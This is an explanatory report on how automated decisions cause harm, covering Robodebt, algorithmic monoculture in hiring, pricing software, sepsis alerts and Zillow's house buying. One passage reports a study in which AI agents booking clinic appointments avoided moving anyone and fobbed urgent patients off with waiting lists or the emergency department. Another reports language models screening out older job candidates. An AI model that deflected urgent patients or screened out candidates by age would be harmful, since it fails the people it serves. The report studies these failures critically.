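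Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $200. (The real rules were more complicated.) Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
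|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due according to the software | not claimed | $100 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing, but the software calculates an overpayment of $400 in each of 13 fortnights. That totals $5,200, and a 10% penalty brings the debt to $5,720. If the employer had reported the exact dates of her job, the software would have averaged her income over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers had to report only the financial year.

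Glenn describes a case in which almost exactly this happened to a woman, Ms H. She left a job in November 2010, moved and claimed benefit. In 2016 the department averaged her income from that job over the full year and told her she owed $5,874.53. It asked for payslips from a business that had since changed owners several times, and a debt collector demanded immediate payment. The debt was eventually reduced to zero. Irregular income is also common among people who stay in work. Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, cites official figures for 2014 showing that pay varied between pay periods for about 53% of casual workers.

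Ms H had to prove that she did not owe the money. Under the old process, the department had to establish a debt, and it could compel employers to give it information. Under Robodebt it stopped using that power, and people had to find evidence of their earnings from up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online.

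### What the Australian trials tested

The department expanded the scheme in stages. After a pilot in 2015, its staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. In July 2016 it released the online system to about 1,000 people, and in September it began sending 20,000 notices a week, about the number of cases it had previously investigated in a year.

Glenn gives two reasons why the manual stage was a poor guide. Everyone who replied at that stage spoke to an officer, who could listen to an explanation, say what evidence was needed and enter the figures. The department had also started with the riskier cases, so later cases were likely to include more discrepancies that were not debts. The royal commission adds that the 20,000 files already investigated for each year had probably yielded most of the money.

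In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. This result did predict what would happen, since the software averaged the income of anyone who did not reply and would therefore average most people's. By late January 2017, it had raised debts this way against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. The commission found that the department had gone ahead without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual stage.

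Another figure was falsely reassuring. In about 20% of cases, the person explained the discrepancy and the department raised no debt. Glenn took some comfort that this share was about the same under the old process. But under the old process an officer had investigated the other 80%, while under Robodebt many people in that group had not replied, or had confirmed a correct annual total without knowing that the software would average it. The department had not estimated how many debts were too high or too low. HMRC was similarly misled by a steady match rate, which did not reveal the change from one year of travel data to five.

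The department also received fewer than one complaint for every hundred letters, partly because it did not count requests to reassess a debt. But by January 2017, newspapers were reporting many wrong debts. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, the first chapter of a Senate committee's report, says the online scheme affected at least 200,000 people between November 2016 and March 2017.

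The government kept the scheme. About four-fifths of the 1.15 million reviews came after the start of 2017, judging by figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). Ministers relied on Glenn's report, which had found the debts accurate given the information available to the department. The government's senior legal adviser contradicted this in September 2019, advising that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. Two months later the government stopped raising debts on that basis. It eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

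### Did scale cause the harm?

Averaging was unlawful at any scale. The law based benefits on what a person actually received in each fortnight, so Ms H's debt would have been just as wrong if hers had been the only case. This could be discovered without a trial, and lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing that proposal, and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

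Scale helps explain why the department adopted an unlawful method. Officers had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. Having officers investigate hundreds of thousands of discrepancies as they had before would have taken far more staff than the department could pay for. The expected savings depended on software that could reach a result without an officer, which averaging made possible because it always gives a result.

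HMRC's case is more mixed. Any claimant whose payments it stopped based on an incomplete flight record was harmed, whether there were 3,000 others or 23,000. The missing employment check was also a fault in each decision, but it appeared only when HMRC expanded the programme faster than it could find experienced staff. Even a careful reviewer of the pilot's files would have found the check in place.

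In both countries, another harm, the delay in correcting errors, did depend on the number of cases. An officer has time to sort out one person's wrong debt or stopped payment over the phone, but when thousands of people call in the same few weeks, each waits longer. Callers to the Australian department's general lines faced long waits, and the department had to bring in many short-term staff to deal with enquiries. HMRC set up a dedicated team to answer calls. How much longer people waited for a correction is unknown, because HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment.

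## What happens when many organisations automate the same decision?

In both benefit programmes, one agency made every decision. People looking for a job or a loan can try one organisation after another, but this helps them only if the organisations judge differently. When many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, this is called algorithmic monoculture. Most research on it concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers use software to screen or rank applicants. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies used products from one vendor, HireVue.

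The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. But monoculture can also do harm when nothing unusual happens.

### A better model that leaves every firm worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms buy it, they get the same one. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

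Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. A ranking is either correct or puts the best candidate last and leaves the other two in order. Each firm's staff make this mistake 40% of the time, independently of the other firm's. The vendor's model makes it 20% of the time.

If both firms rely on their staff, they miss the best candidate only when both make the mistake, which happens 16% of the time. If both use the model, they miss her 20% of the time, because the second firm reads the same wrong ranking as the first. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

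| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Firm uses the model | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Each firm does better with the model whether or not its rival has it, so both buy it. They then average 5.0 each, when they would have averaged 5.2 if neither had bought it. A firm that tried the model before its rival did would see its average rise from 5.2 to 6.4, so the trial would look like a clear success.

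Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of staff accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate in each ranking must on average be better than the second. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

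The conditions hold for several standard models of ranking errors, but not all. Suppose rankings typically err by putting the worst candidate first, and each does so 20% of the time. If two firms use independent rankings, one of them will hire that candidate 36% of the time, because either ranking may err. If they share a ranking, the figure is 20%. A second independent ranking adds a chance of hiring a bad candidate as well as a chance of finding a good one.

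The losses in the worked cases are mostly small. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case with three candidates, where firms lose about 4%, and another with three firms, where they lose about 0.2%. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) extend the model to any number of firms and rankings. They prove that firms choosing for themselves get at least half of the best achievable total, provided that rankings are more often right than wrong about any two candidates. They find this reassuring, though the guarantee still allows a loss of up to half. In the example above, the firms would do best if one used the model and the other used its staff, and they fall 11% short of that total.

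### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data run from December 2018 to December 2022 and contain 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Unlike data from a single employer, these records make it possible to check whether people rejected by one employer are also rejected by others.

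Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database by how they play. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 42% of applicants. Employers were unlikely to consider these applicants further, since a position drew 2,404 applications on average.

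Pymetrics had 555 models, and only 42 of them served more than one company, so this was a partial monoculture. But 12 of its games were the same for every position, and it reused a person's results for 330 days. Models that give similar weight to the same results tend to reject the same people.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If each position independently rejected 42% of its applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four and about one in 6,000 from all ten. The researchers' baseline also assumes independent decisions but uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate was above it for every number of applications. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people.

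They then applied the same method to an experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Those companies did not share a single screening system, and their decisions fitted the baseline well:

| Applications | Expected to get no call back | Actually got no call back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
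| 5 | 25.3% | 27.7% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of repeated rejections may therefore be peculiar to centralised screening. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Kline's team wrote its résumés to be equally appealing. None of the fictitious applicants had much reason to be rejected everywhere, whereas some real applicants are weaker than others. Suppose that half of applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at any employer, the other half have an 80% chance, and employers share no software. The average rejection rate is 50%, so the baseline predicts that about 0.1% of people who apply to ten employers will be rejected by all of them. The actual figure would be about 5%, nearly all from the weaker half.

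The researchers acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality. Their data show that rejections fall on the same people more often than chance would explain, but not how much of this comes from the shared vendor and how much from real differences between applicants. The data also do not show that the games measure anything relevant to the job.

A simulation shows that the rejected people were suitable for some jobs, at least by the models' own standards. The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, and each of the 939 people with results was recommended by at least 52. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then simulated each person's applications using only models that had also judged people who applied for the same jobs as that person. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected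 every time below one in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Most real applicants had made only one application through pymetrics, and a recommendation only gets an application to a recruiter.

### How pooling hid racial disparities

US regulators treat a hiring process as suspect if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The company's own researchers had reported a similar result.

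However, the rule is meant for individual jobs. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended each group at the rate of the most selected one, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have advanced. This happened although pymetrics tries to remove such bias from every model before release. The true numbers may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 did.

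Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose a vendor screens for ten jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants. For nine jobs, it recommends 60 people from each group. For the tenth, it recommends 60 white applicants and 30 Black ones. The ratio of Black to white recommendations for the tenth job is 0.5, a serious failure, but across all ten jobs it is 570 to 600, or 0.95.

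If hiring software produces a racial disparity in one job, that is harmful even when the vendor has only one client, so the harm does not appear only at scale. But a vendor with many clients can average its results over more jobs, which can hide the disparity, and New York City's rules for auditing hiring software appear to let vendors pool their figures this way.

### Language models from different companies

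Buying from different suppliers may not make decisions more varied. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten openly available language models, each from a different developer. Each model read a job vacancy and two career profiles and chose which candidate to call for an interview. The researchers changed the name and graduation year on one profile to suggest a different race, gender or age, and repeated each comparison 20 times. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

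The researchers tested two versions of each model: a base version, trained only to predict text, and a finished version, trained further to follow instructions. The base versions excluded 5.6% of candidates and the finished versions excluded 17.3%. If each model had chosen between the two candidates by coin toss, the figure would have been about 1%.

Much of the agreement reflects competence. The finished models gave more weight to skills, degrees and past jobs, and good models should agree when one candidate is clearly a better match. But the further training also lowered older candidates' chances in eight of the ten models. The finished models excluded 20.1% of candidates who seemed to be 45 or older, compared with 14.5% of those who seemed to be 35 or younger. An older applicant who faces this bias at one firm is likely to face it at the next, even if the two firms use different models.

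Each candidate faced the same single rival in all ten tests, so the 17.3% figure is not an estimate for a real labour market. The models were also fairly small, and the profiles were much shorter than real résumés.

Any measure of excess agreement also depends on how often independent judges would be expected to agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) looked at how 72 language models answered about 14,000 exam questions. The models agreed far more often than expected when the baseline was based only on each model's overall accuracy. When the baseline also allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than expected. Weak job applicants are like hard questions, so allowing for differences between applicants might also shrink the excess in the pymetrics data.

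The correction can also hide a real monoculture. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will simply look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 models of one type, whose excess agreement appeared only when the researchers added models of other types for comparison.

### Do more people go without a job?

Raghavan, who wrote the 2021 paper with Jon Kleinberg, has since argued that critics overstate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that employers have a roughly fixed number of jobs to fill. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. A candidate who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, because the person who beat her has already been hired.

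This is a good answer to the usual argument about systemic rejection, including the example of the five lenders in the first section. There, every lender approves anyone above a fixed threshold, so five different models would approve more people in total than one shared model. Hedden and Raghavan object that such examples assume there are more opportunities when the models differ. They think lending resembles hiring, because lenders have a limited amount of money. The objection hardly applies to benefits with fixed conditions, where one person can qualify without taking another's place. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

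If firms share a ranking of job candidates and all pursue the same few people, some jobs can go unfilled. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) finds that outcomes can improve greatly when firms use a shared ranking strategically instead of just following it. For example, a firm that expects to lose the top candidate to a rival might approach someone further down the list.

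A shared model could still concentrate joblessness on one group, but it isn't necessarily more likely to do so than 90 separate models. One model seems more likely to be biased against a group than 90 models are to share that bias, but Hedden and Raghavan note that people can miss out without coming last anywhere. Someone whom all 90 models rank second could lose each job to a different rival. If nothing is known about the models, so that every ranking is equally likely, a group's risk is the same whether employers share a model or use separate ones. Sharing is worse if every available model is strongly prejudiced against one group or another.

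The same person can go without work year after year even when employers rank candidates differently and their rankings change. Suppose two firms each hire one person. One ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B again gets no job. If the firms shared a single ranking, a change in who came last would always change who missed out.

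The example proves that varied models don't guarantee turnover, but it doesn't show which system has more of it in practice. That depends on what the models reward. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that a long period of unemployment makes future interviews less likely. If a shared model lowers people's scores for gaps in employment, the people it ranks last this year will start next year with a longer gap.

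### What a shared model fails to find out

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared model wastes information. They discuss a model by Peng and Garg in which many firms judge candidates with independent errors. As the number of firms grows, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100%, because a good candidate needs only one firm to notice her. The result reverses if the firms' errors are sometimes enormous. Jobs then go to whoever has the largest error in their favour, and hiring becomes no better than choosing at random.

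Independent errors are also rarer than the theory assumes. Hiring managers tend to share biases, such as overrating attractive people and underrating those with foreign accents, and separate models often learn from overlapping data.

Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of exploration perhaps the most convincing objection. If employers all learn from the same records, a run of bad luck can make them give up permanently on a good type of candidate, as the lender did with the small college's graduates. Suppose any one set of records has a 20% chance of leading to this mistake. If five groups of employers each learn only from their own records, the chance that all five make it falls to about one in 3,000. Hedden and Raghavan prove more generally that, for a choice between two options, separate groups are more likely than a single group to produce the evidence that identifies the better one,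 given enough time.

Hiring forces some exploration, since only one firm can employ the top candidate and the others have to try someone else. Even with this exploration, in a simulation of 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, firms with separate initial information did better than firms that all started with the same information.

One proposed remedy is an ensemble, which combines many models into one, for example by averaging their scores. All firms then use the same ranking, but it draws on the information in all the separate models. In one study's simulations, ensembles chose better candidates than separate models or an ordinary shared model did.

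They doubt that this is always practical. An ensemble of hiring managers' opinions would need every manager to assess every candidate, which is the work firms bought the software to avoid. It would also be hard to keep up to date, because once firms stop making their own assessments, there are no new independent judgements to average.

### Does it matter who gets an interview?

The central disagreement is about whether being screened out matters apart from its effect on who gets hired. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who proposed varying the models in her earlier article with Hellman and worked on the pymetrics study, thinks it does, because it excludes people from opportunity. In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that applicants have a chance at a job only if their score guarantees that a person will consider them. She argues that applicants whom every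 firm screens out could reasonably reject the arrangement, provided that a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than shift it to other people. She takes no position on whether being considered by a person is good in itself.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the title when the season began. They accept that an interview can give someone confidence and practice. But an applicant who passes the software screen without ever knowing it gains little or nothing from that, so they look only at who ends up with a job. They also study an extreme case in which software makes the whole decision.

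That choice leaves out much of what Creel cares about. Suppose five firms each interview 20 of the same 100 applicants and hire one:

| How firms choose whom to interview | Interviews | People with at least one | People with none | People hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use the same ranking | 100 | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| All use the same ranking, with a partial lottery | 100 | about 41 | about 59 | 5 |
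| Each uses an independent ranking | 100 | about 67 | about 33 | 5 |

The number of people hired is the same each time, as Hedden and Raghavan say it must be. But if interviewers learn things that aren't in the software's data, screening affects who gets hired, because an applicant the model underrates can impress an interviewer only if they meet. It then matters whether interviewers meet 20 people or 67, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If interviewers mostly add prejudice and noise, wider interviewing might produce worse choices.

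The partial lottery in the second row is one form of the randomisation that Creel prefers. Each firm interviews the top ten, then draws ten more at random from the next 40. This doubles the number of people who meet an employer without requiring the firms to buy different software. How much a firm loses by using the lottery depends on how well the scores predict performance. If applicants ranked 11th and 50th are about equally likely to do well, it loses almost nothing. The bottom 50 still get no interviews.

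Another argument concerns fairness. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something that cannot be divided should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with slightly weaker claims should have slightly smaller chances, not zero. Hedden and Raghavan answer that better-qualified candidates may have a stronger claim to a job. Even if Broome is right, they add, a system that gives everyone some chance may be further from the ideal than one that does not. If two people ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first is closer to that than tossing a coin.

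Their reply works when the model reliably identifies the better-qualified candidate. The case for a lottery is strongest near the threshold, where the model often can't do this and a firm that always prefers a score of 0.51 to one of 0.49 may be treating noise as a difference in merit.

### Separate systems that react to one another

Automated systems at different organisations can cause harm together just by responding to what the others do, even if the organisations don't share a model.

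When competing sellers all use software that matches price cuts quickly, prices can stay high without any agreement between them. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents, earning €400 each. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 8,000 litres, it earns €480 a day until the other matches the cut. Both then sell 5,000 litres at a margin of 6 cents and earn €300, so the cut is profitable only if the rival is slow to respond. If both stations use software that matches any cut within minutes, neither has a reason to lower its price, and drivers pay more. If only one station has the software, it can still gain by undercutting its slower rival, so competition continues.

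In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that in German markets with two petrol stations, margins rose only when both stations had automated their prices. A trial at one station in such a market would therefore have missed the effect. The researchers had no list of stations that used pricing software, so they inferred its use from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices, and they may have misclassified some stations. The result fits a warning from Jo and colleagues that firms which independently adopt similar pricing algorithms may keep prices high without intending to.

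Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a newer version of the problem with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In each test, several people wanted something from the same limited resource. Either one agent acted for all of them, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could send one another messages. The table gives results for two models made by the company Anthropic:

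| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full clinic calendar | Patients booked successfully | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

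In the clinic, an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone's routine appointment, and the booking counted as a success only if the moved patient got a new appointment. Agents often avoided moving anyone. Sonnet 5's agents tended to offer a waiting list, advice or the emergency department instead, and Opus 5's agents often booked a later day. In the computing budget case, the problem grew with the number of users. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action at all fell from 66% in groups of 4 people to 10% in groups of 16.

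In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honored the request about twice as often as a team of agents did. The agent that placed the order was almost always sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message arrived.

These results do not show that agents coordinate worse than people would, because the researchers did not test people. The single agent also had the advantage of receiving everyone's information directly. When each clinic patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, the gap nearly closed for some models.

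Simple rules removed much of the harm. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent in the clinic not to fob urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call. Success with Opus 5 rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. For group orders, they blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed now succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. Such rules require someone with authority over all the agents or the platform they share. A clinic can set conditions for using its calendar, but there may be nobody with that authority when competing companies' systems meet in an open market.

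## Why do automated systems fail together when conditions change?

A model learns from records of one time and place, and an institution then uses it in another. Any difference in conditions between the two is called a distribution shift. The model itself can cause a shift, as when a lender's predictions raise the default rate, but so can outside events such as a virus, a housing boom or a new law. If hundreds of organisations use the same software, one shift can cause the same errors in all of them at once.

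Many systems face different conditions from those they were built for as soon as they are put to use. Liu and colleagues note that agencies without the data or staff to train a model often buy one from a vendor, who has usually developed it for a different population, task or setting.

### Three kinds of change

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and 20 of them have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alarm based on their records catches 16 of the 20. It also goes off for 98 of the other 980, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Conditions can then change in three ways:

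- **The mix of people changes.** Half the patients are there for planned operations and have a false-alarm rate of 5%. The other half are emergency cases, with a rate of 15%. If the hospital cancels planned operations and fills the beds with emergencies, the overall rate rises to 15%, although the alarm works as well as before for each kind of patient.
- **The frequency of the outcome changes.** Better hygiene halves the number of sepsis cases.
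- **The link between the facts and the outcome changes.** A new virus gives patients without sepsis the fever and fast breathing that used to point to it, and the false-alarm rate doubles to 20%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Sepsis cases | Cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| More emergency patients | 20 | 16 | 147 | 10% |
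| Less sepsis | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| New virus | 20 | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |

The share of correct alarms falls by the same amount in the last two cases, but the remedies differ. When sepsis becomes rarer, the developer only has to correct the model's estimate of how common it is. After the virus arrives, the model has to relearn how strongly fever indicates sepsis.

The virus raises false alarms from 98 to 196 per 1,000 patients. If a nurse needs ten minutes to rule out each one, that work grows from 16 hours to 33. A hospital that had this problem alone could borrow nurses from another, or notice that alarms elsewhere were still normal. It loses both options if every hospital in the region uses the tool, because false alarms then double in all of them on the same day. That loss is the part of the harm that depends on scale. Buying different alarms would help only if they did not rely on fever,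 because the virus would set off any that did.

### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

Something similar happened in the spring of 2020. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical software company Epic Systems released in 2018, was running in hundreds of US hospitals. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after the first case of COVID-19:

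| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert rose partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But having fewer healthy patients can't explain why the number of alerts also rose, by 43%.

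The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses had reported that there were too many. The alert counts don't establish that the system had become less accurate, although *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* repeats a common account that it could not adapt to changing patient demographics. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the new patients were dangerously ill. More than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave went to intensive care or died. Even a correct alert may have been of limited use, though, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections.

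The same product also did badly in a test unrelated to pandemic alert counts. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study of 38,455 hospital stays, measured an AUC of only 0.63 and found that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the model's alerts were correct, according to figures in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

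Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms. It would, but it would also miss more cases. Epic's results differed from the study's partly because each defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

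### What the later version does

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a formula with fixed weights. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They compared the versions at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

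| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better in all four systems, but a hospital still can't copy another's settings, because the score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another. False alarms also remain common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found that 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, but only 4% of individual alerts were right, because the model rescores each patient many times a day.

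Local training corrects for differences between hospitals, but it does not prepare a model for a change that none of them has seen. If a hospital had trained the second version on its 2019 patients, the training data would have included no COVID-19 cases. Neither of these studies tested such a sudden change.

### Zillow's house purchases

In 2018, Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses for cash, renovating them and reselling them. To do this, it had to predict what each house would sell for some months later. In the year to August 2021, US house prices rose by nearly 20%, the largest one-year rise in the history of the main index, according to *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles* (Carlson, 2021).

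In November, Zillow Group (2021) announced it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more in the third quarter than it now expected to get back. Zillow told shareholders in a letter, quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, that forecasts had missed "in both directions by much more than we modeled as possible".

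When a company uses a model to price the houses it buys, errors that differ from house to house largely cancel out. If each of 10,000 purchase prices is wrong by about 10% in a random direction, the average error is only about 0.1%. But if the model's forecast for the whole market is 3% too high, the company overpays by 3% on every house, which adds up to $117 million on 10,000 houses at $390,000 each. Buying more houses therefore protects the company against random errors but increases its losses from shared ones.

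However, the forecast accounts for less than half of the money Zillow lost. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report, gives the home division's 2021 loss as $881 million. Write-downs for overpaying made up $408 million, and closing the business cost about $80 million. The remaining $390 million or so came from other costs, in a business that had already lost $320 million in 2020. The report also lists a shortage of renovation capacity as a cause, which management could have prepared for by buying more slowly. Renovation delays also make a forecasting problem worse, because the company has to predict prices further ahead.

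Some of the overpayment may have been deliberate. Investors are suing Zillow, and Zillow Group (2026) reproduces a judge's summary of their complaint in an appendix filed with the US Supreme Court. The investors allege that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started a programme called "Project Ketchup", in which managers added up to 7% to the algorithm's price to win more houses. Purchases more than doubled in a quarter. They also allege that Zillow cut contractors' pay, so many of them took less work and unsold houses piled up.

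No court has ruled on whether this is true. An appeals court decided in September 2025 that the investors can sue as a group, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial for September 2027. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter, so the $304 million write-down comes to about $31,000 a house, or 8% of its average selling price that year. If managers did add several per cent to most offers, that could account for much of the write-down even if the forecast was accurate.

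### Medicaid software and a new law

Software that applies written rules instead of learning from data can fail in the same way when conditions change and its rules no longer fit. Robodebt's averaging rule, for example, suited only people with steady pay. A new law is the clearest case, since an answer that was right can become wrong the day the law takes effect.

Medicaid is the US public health insurance for people who are disabled or have low incomes, and states rely on contractors' software to decide who qualifies. A 2025 federal law requires many adults in 42 states and Washington, D.C. to prove from 2027 that they work or do something similar for 80 hours a month, unless they are exempt. From 31 December 2026, states must also check the eligibility of millions of adults twice a year. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* found that contractors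 had estimated that changing the software would cost at least $45.6 million in just five states. Iowa's contractor first estimated that adding a state work requirement would cost up to $7 million. Four months later, it estimated about $20.3 million for the federal requirement and other Medicaid changes. A Vermont official said the law had forced the state "to essentially drop everything else".

The law will remove many people from Medicaid even if the software works perfectly. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work requirement to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. Errors would add to that number, and they are likely because the same systems have made mistakes under the old rules.

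KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* describes one of these mistakes. Marie Noon, who has a rare form of arthritis, applied in August 2025 to a programme for disabled people who work. The programme should have counted only half her earnings. According to her lawyer, the state had information about her disability, but the software did not register her as disabled, so it counted all her earnings and refused her. She paid for eight daily medicines herself until the state approved her in January.

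Michigan's health department says it knows of no systemic problem with disability cases. Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs the system, says it found no faults that routinely cause such denials, and that each state owns its system and sets the specifications. If so, similar mistakes in Texas and Tennessee, where Deloitte also has contracts, need not come from shared code. But the states do share the same deadline and a small number of contractors. At least 25 have hired Deloitte for such systems, and all of these systems need changes at about the same time.

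A fault can also go unnoticed until conditions change. KFF Health News reported that advocates in Michigan saw a pattern of disabled people losing coverage when the state resumed regular eligibility checks after the pandemic. A faulty check does no harm while checks are suspended, but once they resume it affects everyone whose renewal is due.

### Why the systems stay the same

Institutions often keep using a system after conditions have changed because they don't yet know that it is wrong. Zillow could check a forecast against the actual price only when it sold the house. In the third quarter of 2021 it sold 3,032 houses and bought about three times as many, so it was making purchases faster than it could check its forecasts.

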